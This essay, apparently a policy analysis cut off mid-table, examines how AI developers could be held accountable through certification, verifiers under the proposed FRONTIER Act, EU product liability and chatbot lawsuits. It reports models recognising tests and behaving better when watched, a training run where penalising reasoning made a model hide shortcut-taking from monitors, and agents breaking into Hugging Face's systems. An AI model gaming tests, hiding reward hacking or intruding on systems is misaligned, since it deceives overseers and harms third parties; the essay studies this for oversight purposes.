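People at Volkswagen wrote the software to pass the test, and American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. An AI model, however, can learn to recognize tests without anyone wanting it to. The stage of training in which o3's awareness of being tested rose contained no alignment tests. The model earned reward for solving problems, and thinking about how a grader will judge a solution often helps it earn that reward.

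Safety training might have the same effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training a model on honeypots may teach it to distinguish them from real work.

A law that punishes only deliberate cheating would not cover any of this. Even Illinois's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might not apply, because accurately publishing a flattering score is not obviously misleading. The case against the developer is stronger if it knew that the model had recognized the test and did not disclose it.

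Emissions law offers a better template, because its definition of a defeat device does not depend on anyone's motive. A device counts if it makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. An AI rule could likewise depend on whether a model behaves substantially worse in ordinary use than in the tests behind its certificate. This would be harder to apply than the rule for cars, because AI behavior has no single measure like grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The evaluator would need many pairs of similar tasks, with one task in each pair from a test and the other from real use.

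### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also accidentally make their models harder to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

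During the run, the model's use of words associated with such shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody reading only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

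In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. So the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the penalized run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

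The result suggests that penalizing reports of misconduct can reduce the reporting without reducing the misconduct. It comes from one small run of one company's model, and it is not evidence about how developers respond to lawsuits or fines. But it does imply that a certificate should not depend on how rarely a model's reasoning mentions cheating, because a developer could meet that standard by training the model not to mention it.

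### What a compliance rule can require

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It did not tell them what the tests would be. An AI regulator could also keep some of its tests secret and make them resemble real work as closely as possible. To check for the vaccine accident, an evaluator could copy a real warehouse's scheduling system, include the usual emails and half-finished orders, and pass on the wholesaler's request word for word.

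Tests of AI models can't always be as realistic as road tests of cars, because regulators cannot safely let a model attack a working warehouse. The rule could therefore also require evaluators to report how often a model showed signs of recognizing the test. Suppose the model shuts down refrigeration in 3 of 200 test runs, or 1.5%. If its reasoning mentions a test in 120 of the runs and all three shutdowns happen in the other 80, the rate in those 80 is 3.75%, which may be closer to what customers will see. That rate could still be too low if the model recognized the test in some of the 80 runs without mentioning it.

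Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare for any practical test. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks has a 98% chance of completing 200 test tasks without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulations of deployment and monitoring of models in training and internal use. Developers need to monitor internal use because a model can do damage before any customer has it. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

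Detecting a catastrophe after it happens is too late, so monitoring is more useful if it catches unsuccessful attempts, such as a model probing a refrigeration system it had no reason to touch. Some of the evidence should also come from outside the developer. Engineers at West Virginia University did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, and outside evaluators can likewise buy access to a released AI model. But a developer can close the evaluators' accounts, so the rule would have to forbid this when it is retaliation for an unwelcome finding.

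A certificate should also lapse when good evidence contradicts the tests behind it. Volkswagen kept selling the cars during the sixteen months between the publication of the road results and its admission. Under California's original SB 813, a developer would have kept its defense during a delay like that unless its verifier withdrew the certificate. A regulator could instead suspend the certificate as soon as a second evaluator reproduced the dangerous behavior, and restore it if the developer fixed the problem or showed that the finding was wrong. Requiring reproduction would prevent a competitor from getting a rival's certificate suspended with a weak complaint.

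## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers and no shield for developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress is considering, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. It would also let the government order a second assessment of a model and suspend dangerous models. Unlike early versions of California's SB 813, it would not protect a developer from lawsuits if a verifier had approved its safety measures.

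Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still showed the July text as the latest version and the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

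The bill's strictest duties apply to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they do, much as Illinois's SB 315 requires. The largest developers must do the same and also have a verifier judge whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough.

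The verifier looks only at catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The $60 million vaccine accident is too small to count, but the $2 billion version would count if a court treated the break-ins at all the warehouses as one incident.

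### One assessment from start to finish

A would-be verifier first sends a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The plan explains how the verifier will test whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, what it will do about deficiencies and how its methods will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

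The developer then chooses one of the licensed verifiers. On request, the developer must give the verifier timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the verifier must describe any material limits on that access in its report. In the vaccine example, the verifier would learn that the developer had tested the model's hacking ability only ten times, on an office network, and could report that the test was too weak. An auditor under the Illinois law could pass the same developer for accurately disclosing what it did.

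A verifier that finishes its report on June 1 must send it to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and the changes needed to fix them. A senior person at the verifier signs it, certifying that it is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer has until June 15 to tell the verifier what it has done or will do in response. The verifier then has seven days to give the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, which means June 22 at the latest. By July 1 the developer must send the opinion and a summary of the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

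Simultaneous delivery makes it harder for a developer to suppress a report it dislikes. The developer can still dispute a draft, because the bill does not forbid verifiers from sharing one.

The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. If it learns between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, or that the developer's reply was misleading, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. These duties also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

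If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and then, after a full finding, for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

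### Penalties without a defense

A developer that denies its verifier access, misses a deadline or misleads the government in its reply faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Each day the violation continues counts as another violation, so a misleading reply left uncorrected for a year could cost up to $365 million. Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million.

The bill contains no penalty for failing the assessment itself. A developer that gets a bad report must respond to it and publish it, but the bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the recommended changes. Regulations could change this, since the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules exist, a developer could tell the verifier that it planned to do very little, receive an unfavorable opinion, and keep selling the model unless the Secretary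 found an imminent danger.

If the model spoiled $2 billion worth of vaccines, the warehouses could still sue for negligence and show the jury an unfavorable report that the developer had ignored. A favorable report would help the developer but would not end the case. A lenient verifier would therefore be less useful to a developer than under SB 813's original version, which made a certificate a full defense. It would still help, because an unfavorable report could scare customers, help plaintiffs and prompt an emergency order.

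The bill makes it fairly hard for developers to hide test results. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, and it may not knowingly give a false impression of them. If its model had shut down refrigeration in 3 of 200 attempts, leaving this out would probably break that rule. The developer would also break the law by withholding the test records from a verifier that asked for them. But the duty to give access applies "upon request", so the verifier has to know what to ask for.

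### Immunity and license loss for verifiers

The legal shield in the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers. If a licensed verifier assesses a model that later causes a catastrophe, victims cannot sue the verifier under state or federal law for their losses. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be guilty of willful misconduct.

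The warehouse owners in the $2 billion accident would have no claim against the verifier, even if it had deliberately lied, because the accident destroyed property but hurt nobody. But the immunity covers only catastrophic risks, so the owner who lost $60 million at a single warehouse could at least try to sue the verifier.

The argument for giving verifiers immunity is that a firm with a few hundred employees could never pay for a catastrophe. Insurers might refuse to cover the firm, and few organizations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Losing its license would put a specialized verifier out of business, so the bill can threaten it with roughly the same loss as a huge damages award. But a lawsuit would also let victims obtain the verifier's files and prove misconduct that officials had missed, whereas under the bill they depend on the Under Secretary to investigate.

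The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This is close to the outcome anchor, but the Under Secretary could revoke a license before any accident, after discovering that a model's safeguards were inadequate. An accident would not automatically end a license, since a model with acceptable safeguards can still cause harm. In practice, though, a catastrophe would be the most likely reason for anyone to reopen an old assessment.

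A verifier can keep its license if it shows that:

- it identified the relevant weakness in a report
- it recommended changes that would have been adequate
- the failure happened because the developer did not make those changes, and not because of any flaw in the verifier's own work.

This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to look for dangers and document them. It distinguishes a verifier that missed the refrigeration problem from one that found it but was told it would not be fixed. California's 2025 bill had no such exception, so a verifier that warned about a problem could have lost its status just as one that ignored it could.

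The exception also rewards excessive warnings. A verifier that lists a hundred possible weaknesses and recommends an expensive fix for each can point to a relevant warning after almost any failure. The developer is unlikely to fix them all, and neither it nor the Under Secretary can easily tell which few matter.

A verifier has the least incentive to warn of a weakness when the warning would drive away a client. Suppose, hypothetically, that a license is worth $50 million in future profit and each client is worth $10 million. The verifier finds a serious weakness that, if unreported, gives it a 2% chance of later losing its license. Reporting the weakness saves the verifier an expected $1 million, so it gains only if reporting raises the chance of losing the client by less than 10 percentage points. For a far-fetched weakness with a 0.01% chance of losing it the license, a warning saves only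 $5,000, but is still worthwhile because the client will hardly care and the warning takes an hour to write. The verifier could therefore produce a report that contains many minor warnings but omits the one finding that would delay a release.

The signed opinion limits this tactic. After the developer has fixed sixty of the hundred weaknesses, the verifier has to state whether that is enough. If it says yes and one of the other forty causes a catastrophe, the verifier will struggle to blame the developer alone. If it always says no, developers will hire other verifiers. The changes it recommends must also be adequate, which rules out vague advice to "improve security".

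### Choosing the verifier and defining acceptable risk

The bill lets a developer choose its verifier and does not stop it from switching after an unwelcome report. It expressly forbids paying compliance auditors according to their results but does not forbid this for verifiers, whose judgments matter more. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, which could include such a ban. The bill does not provide for the random assignment or pooled payment used in the Gujarat trial. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings but does not have to, so verifiers cannot be sure that anyone will repeat their work.

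Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes that licensed verifiers could update their methods as models changed, so Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill does require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for five years, but the penalties for developers in that part of the bill do not cover a failure to keep them.

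Competition among licensed verifiers would be safer than competition among unlicensed ones, provided the Under Secretary was willing to revoke licenses. Revoking a license may be difficult if only three or four verifiers exist and every large developer needs one. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are.

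The definition of "acceptable" is a deeper problem. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test requires an estimate of the benefits of a model that millions of people may use for purposes nobody has thought of yet. The developer will have the most data for that estimate and an incentive to overstate the benefits.

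Even accurate estimates could lead to too little care. Suppose a model has $50 billion of anticipated benefits and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm, and a developer that refused it would look careless in a negligence suit. But the model passes the bill's test without the safeguard, since $50 billion is more than $10 billion. In Shavell's model, the test is instead whether each additional measure prevents more harm than it costs. The Under Secretary could add that test to the minimum requirements for assessments, which would correct much of the problem without a new statute.

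### Which state laws would survive

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) treats this as overriding state frontier laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The section seems to cover existing laws because it bans enforcement as well as adoption, though a state might argue that a statute already in force is not "new".

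States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate companies that merely use AI, protect children from AI systems and set rules for their own purchases. In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of fifty state laws with uniform standards.

Section 9 does not mention tort law. Negligence and product liability would probably survive, because they apply to everyone and are not rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The immunity for verifiers supports this reading, because it expressly blocks claims under state law and Congress could have used similar language to protect developers.

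A developer could still try the argument that won *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement. If a jury found the developer careless for not hiring a second evaluator, the verdict would resemble a state rule on outside verification, and a verdict for failing to warn the public about a danger would resemble one on disclosure. The exception for general laws is a good answer to this argument, and the medical device statute has no such exception.

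The discussion draft that preceded the bill was clearer on this point. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, it would not have altered remedies under states' common law, the judge-made law that includes most of tort. The July bill drops this language, and a defendant could argue that the omission was deliberate. Restoring the language would be an easy fix.

In other respects, the July version leaves states more power. The draft would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill partly addresses this objection by limiting the override to three areas. A state law that made AI developers pay for certain harms would not count as a general law, but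 the bill might not override it because liability is not one of the three areas.

Some Democrats also want federal law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A House Democrat proposed draft legislation to do this in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Anthropic's draft and other audit plans

That month Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained "sensible policies", according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The draft is clearer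 than the FRONTIER Act about payment, since it would let developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft is much weaker on who may evaluate. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim reports that they could certify themselves and that the draft sets no standards for them. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act counters that pressure by threatening verifiers with the loss of their license, but evaluators under this draft would not need one.

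Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the order in court later. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim explains that the court would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

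A court hearing would protect developers from an official who used safety as a pretext to punish a company, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. The concern is reasonable, but the draft applies only when a catastrophe is already imminent, which is the worst time to wait for a judge. Hashim does think the draft handles developers' security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

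New York legislators have their own verification bills, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly. If the FRONTIER Act passed, New York could not use either bill to impose new verification duties on developers for catastrophic risks. A voluntary scheme like California's would be more likely to survive, because it does not require developers to do anything.

### Evaluation inside a developer

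An outside verifier depends heavily on what a developer's own staff test and are willing to discuss. If the staff find a serious danger and the developer decides not to release the model, the developer can still use it internally. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never released.

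A developer needs some rules on confidential information, since a leak could expose a security weakness or a customer's data. But employees may tell an outside evaluator too little if they aren't sure which conversations would get them fired.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to let verifiers speak to their staff, but it would not prohibit retaliation. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. Three refrigeration shutdowns in a test might not count as such an incident, so an employee who knew about them might say nothing until the verifier asked.

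## The EU Product Liability Directive

Passing an audit does not shield a developer from liability under the European Union's new product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes a manufacturer liable for certain harms from a defective product even if it was careful. Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. American courts have not settled this point.

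The Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date, so products launched on the 9th are also covered. Older products stay under the old rules. A model released in November 2026 could probably still come under the new rules later, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification is a software upgrade.

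Member states must adopt the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law has adopted it, so claims may be weaker at first in countries that miss the deadline.

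### Whose losses count

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use for work. The Directive excludes property used only for business, so the vaccine warehouse would recover nothing for its $60 million loss. It also doesn't cover people who only lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

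Suppose, though, that the model's interference with the refrigeration also releases ammonia, a common coolant in large cold stores, and the gas damages a night worker's lungs. The worker could claim medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. The worker could sue the developer or the company that built the model into the wholesaler's software, or both. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative in the EU can also be liable. The wholesaler's part in the accident would not reduce what the developer owes the worker.

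Neither a contract nor a national law may limit this liability. For claims like the worker's, a member state therefore could not give certified developers the full defense in California's original SB 813 or cap the damages they owe.

The warehouse would have to sue under ordinary national law, and would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

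Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook. That is a poor answer in the warehouse's case, because a fine under the Act would not pay for its vaccines.

### What the worker has to prove

The worker must prove the injury, a defect in the model, and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect or the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior.

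Under the Directive, warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so honestly disclosing weak tests would not defeat the worker's claim. The same disclosure could have secured immunity under Illinois's SB 3444.

The Directive is less strict than pure strict liability because claimants must still prove a defect. A developer could argue that the public cannot expect a general-purpose model never to make a mistake. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to work out when a software fault justifies damages.

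Much of the evidence would be in the developer's files. Once the worker has sued and shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. It can also require the developer to present technical records in a form that nonspecialists can understand.

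Reed Smith calls this a significant change in countries where claimants have had little access to their opponents' documents. It also warns that many member states do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. At an AI developer, those could include emails about whether a test result should delay a release.

But a court cannot order a developer to disclose the results of a test it never ran. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so an outside evaluator's notes may be harder to obtain than the developer's copy of the report.

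Several presumptions make the worker's case easier to prove.

| What the worker shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The model is defective |
| The model breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The model is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury | The model is defective |
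| The model is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The likely defect, causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The one for difficult cases will probably matter most for AI, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. The worker would have to argue that proof was excessively difficult, but would not have to prove this or explain how the model works. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, which may make the presumption easier to use there.

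### Breaking the rules and following them

Courts presume a product defective if the developer fails to disclose required evidence, which makes hiding a bad test result less attractive. If the developer had seen its model shut down refrigeration in 3 of 200 attempts and withheld the record, the court would presume the model defective. But the record would have helped the worker prove the defect anyway, so a developer that hides it risks little extra in the lawsuit, as under SB 3444. Any further punishment for withholding evidence depends on national law.

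Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption that the product is defective. Compliance creates no presumption in the developer's favor. Courts consider safety rules when judging a product but can still find a compliant one defective, much as American courts can find a compliant company negligent. Compliance is a full defense only if the law's requirements caused the defect.

A clean audit report is likewise only evidence that the model was as safe as the public could expect.

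### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act could supply some of the mandatory safety rules. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

Courts have not yet tested whether breaking these duties would create a presumption of defect. The presumption applies when a product fails a product safety requirement, while a duty to test concerns the company's conduct. A court might also decide that rules about large-scale risks were not meant to protect a single warehouse worker. Because the Code is voluntary, departing from it would not by itself break a mandatory rule, although the developer might also have breached the legal duty behind it.

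The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, look more like traditional product safety rules. But the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027, for systems that are not part of another product, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The Code is more likely to help the worker as evidence. Developers that sign it must write a Safety and Security Framework. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns and monitors them, and who provides assurance that the company is managing them. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

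The worker's lawyers could use the framework to request the records of the people responsible for hacking risks. A court is more likely to grant that request than one for a general search of the developer's files. If the records showed that those people had asked for more computing power to test industrial controls and been refused, this could help make a defect seem likely, though it would not prove one.

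An official investigation could also produce useful evidence. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. A court can consider a regulator's intervention, such as a recall, but the intervention alone does not create a presumption of defect.

### The developer's defenses

A developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service there. This would probably protect a developer whose unreleased model caused damage during a test in California. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

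Manufacturers can usually also escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defense is of little use to most frontier developers, because it does not cover defects that come from software or updates still within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A developer whose model is only a component can also try to prove that the fault lay in the design of the final product, for example because another company gave the model access to industrial controls without safeguards.

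The defense most relevant to testing is the development risk defense. To use it, the developer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

A developer that never tested its model cannot establish this defense just by showing that it knew of no danger. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the defense fails if a university had published a test that would have exposed the fault, even if nobody at the developer had read about it.

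The developer also has to keep up with research after release, because the relevant period includes the time the model remains within the developer's control. If the developer releases a hosted model in January, a researcher publishes a way to expose the fault in March, and the accident happens in June, the developer probably cannot rely on what scientists knew in January.

The Directive does not mention cost, so it is unclear how much testing the standard demands. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 simulated tasks. Taken literally, the state of knowledge makes such a fault discoverable, but a court might hesitate to expect that many tests for every possible danger. The defense would be much stronger if the model detected every known kind of test and behaved well in all of them.

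An objective standard also works less well when a few companies do much of the research that sets it. Outsiders cannot fully study a model whose inner workings they cannot see. If developers do not invent better tests, scientific knowledge advances more slowly and the defense covers more faults. If one developer keeps a better test secret, its competitors can argue that the knowledge was not accessible to them.

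Member states can restrict the defense. Finland excludes it altogether, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A country could remove it for frontier AI if this was proportionate and in the public interest, but it would first have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months.

### Three developers with the same fault

Suppose three developers release models with the same fault, and each model injures a worker in the same way. One had found the fault in 3 of 200 test attempts and released the model anyway. Its records would be strong evidence of a defect, and since it had found the fault, it could not claim that the fault was undiscoverable.

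A developer that never tested its model on industrial controls would have no damaging test record to disclose, but the worker's expert could run the same 200 attempts on a copy of the model. If the model shut down refrigeration again, the result would help prove the defect. It would also defeat the scientific-knowledge defense if the test method had been available while the developer controlled the model.

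The last developer tested industrial controls carefully but missed the fault. Careful testing is not a defense, so the developer escapes liability for a defective model only if it proves that no accessible method would have found the fault. Its test records would support that argument, but the argument would fail if an expert found the fault with an older published method.

A developer that never tested its model can still be better off than one that found a fault and did nothing, because the people it harms have less evidence. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a fault that would cause €20 million of harm to people who can claim. A test that would reliably find the fault costs €300,000. If injured people win 70% of the time against a developer with no test records, its expected liability without testing is €1.4 million.

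If a repair costs €5 million, testing and repairing any fault costs an expected €800,000, so the developer tests. If a repair costs €15 million, the expected cost rises to €1.8 million, and the developer prefers not to test. Society would still be better off with the test, because the expected harm without it is €2 million. If the presumptions raised injured people's chance of winning above 90%, the developer would test in this case too.

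## Lawsuits over chatbots: a developer's own tests as evidence

In the United States, families and state governments have sued AI companies over deaths and injuries that they blame on chatbots. These suits are examples of outcome-anchored accountability, and they rely heavily on what the companies' staff knew, measured and decided before the harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents so far define how careful companies have to be when they develop AI tools.

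### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with bots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become dependent on the bots, that the company had designed them to seem human and keep children talking, and that it had warned nobody of the danger. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices.

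The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its bots write and that the app is not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she thought the app could count as a product because Garcia objected to its design, not the ideas the bots expressed. One alleged design fault was that the app did not check users' ages.

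At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Humanoid Liability's *ai legislation* goes too far in treating the decision as establishing that AI software is a product subject to strict liability. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. No jury will decide either question, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

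### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. Like Garcia, they claim both strict liability and negligence.

Much of their complaint concerns testing. The parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They say the company tested the model mostly with single prompts, although their son's conversations went on for months. They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never cut the conversations off. In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had loosened the model's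 instructions on suicide before the launch.

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. But when the suit became public, OpenAI wrote on its website that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement doesn't show that this weakness caused Adam's death, but it supports the parents' criticism of the tests. The results of a single-prompt test can be accurate and still miss a danger that appears in long conversations, much like the ten attempts on an office network in the vaccine example.

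### Claims by state attorneys general

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a large group of attorneys general has since repeated some of Kentucky's allegations in a notice to the bankruptcy court. The states cite the company's own records and say it sold the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The notice warns possible buyers and is not a lawsuit, so no court will rule on whether it is true.

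Allegations like these suit consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading the public about their products. A state suing under it usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. It can compare what the company told customers with what its staff knew. Publishing bad test results would give a developer a good defense to that claim, but might make a negligence suit harder for the developer to win.

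### How a test result becomes evidence

Once a suit gets past the first stage, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand test logs and emails, and can question employees under oath. They can ask who approved the release, what warnings that person had seen, and whether the company shortened its testing to meet a deadline. The answers can prove different things depending on the claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | How a bad test result can help |
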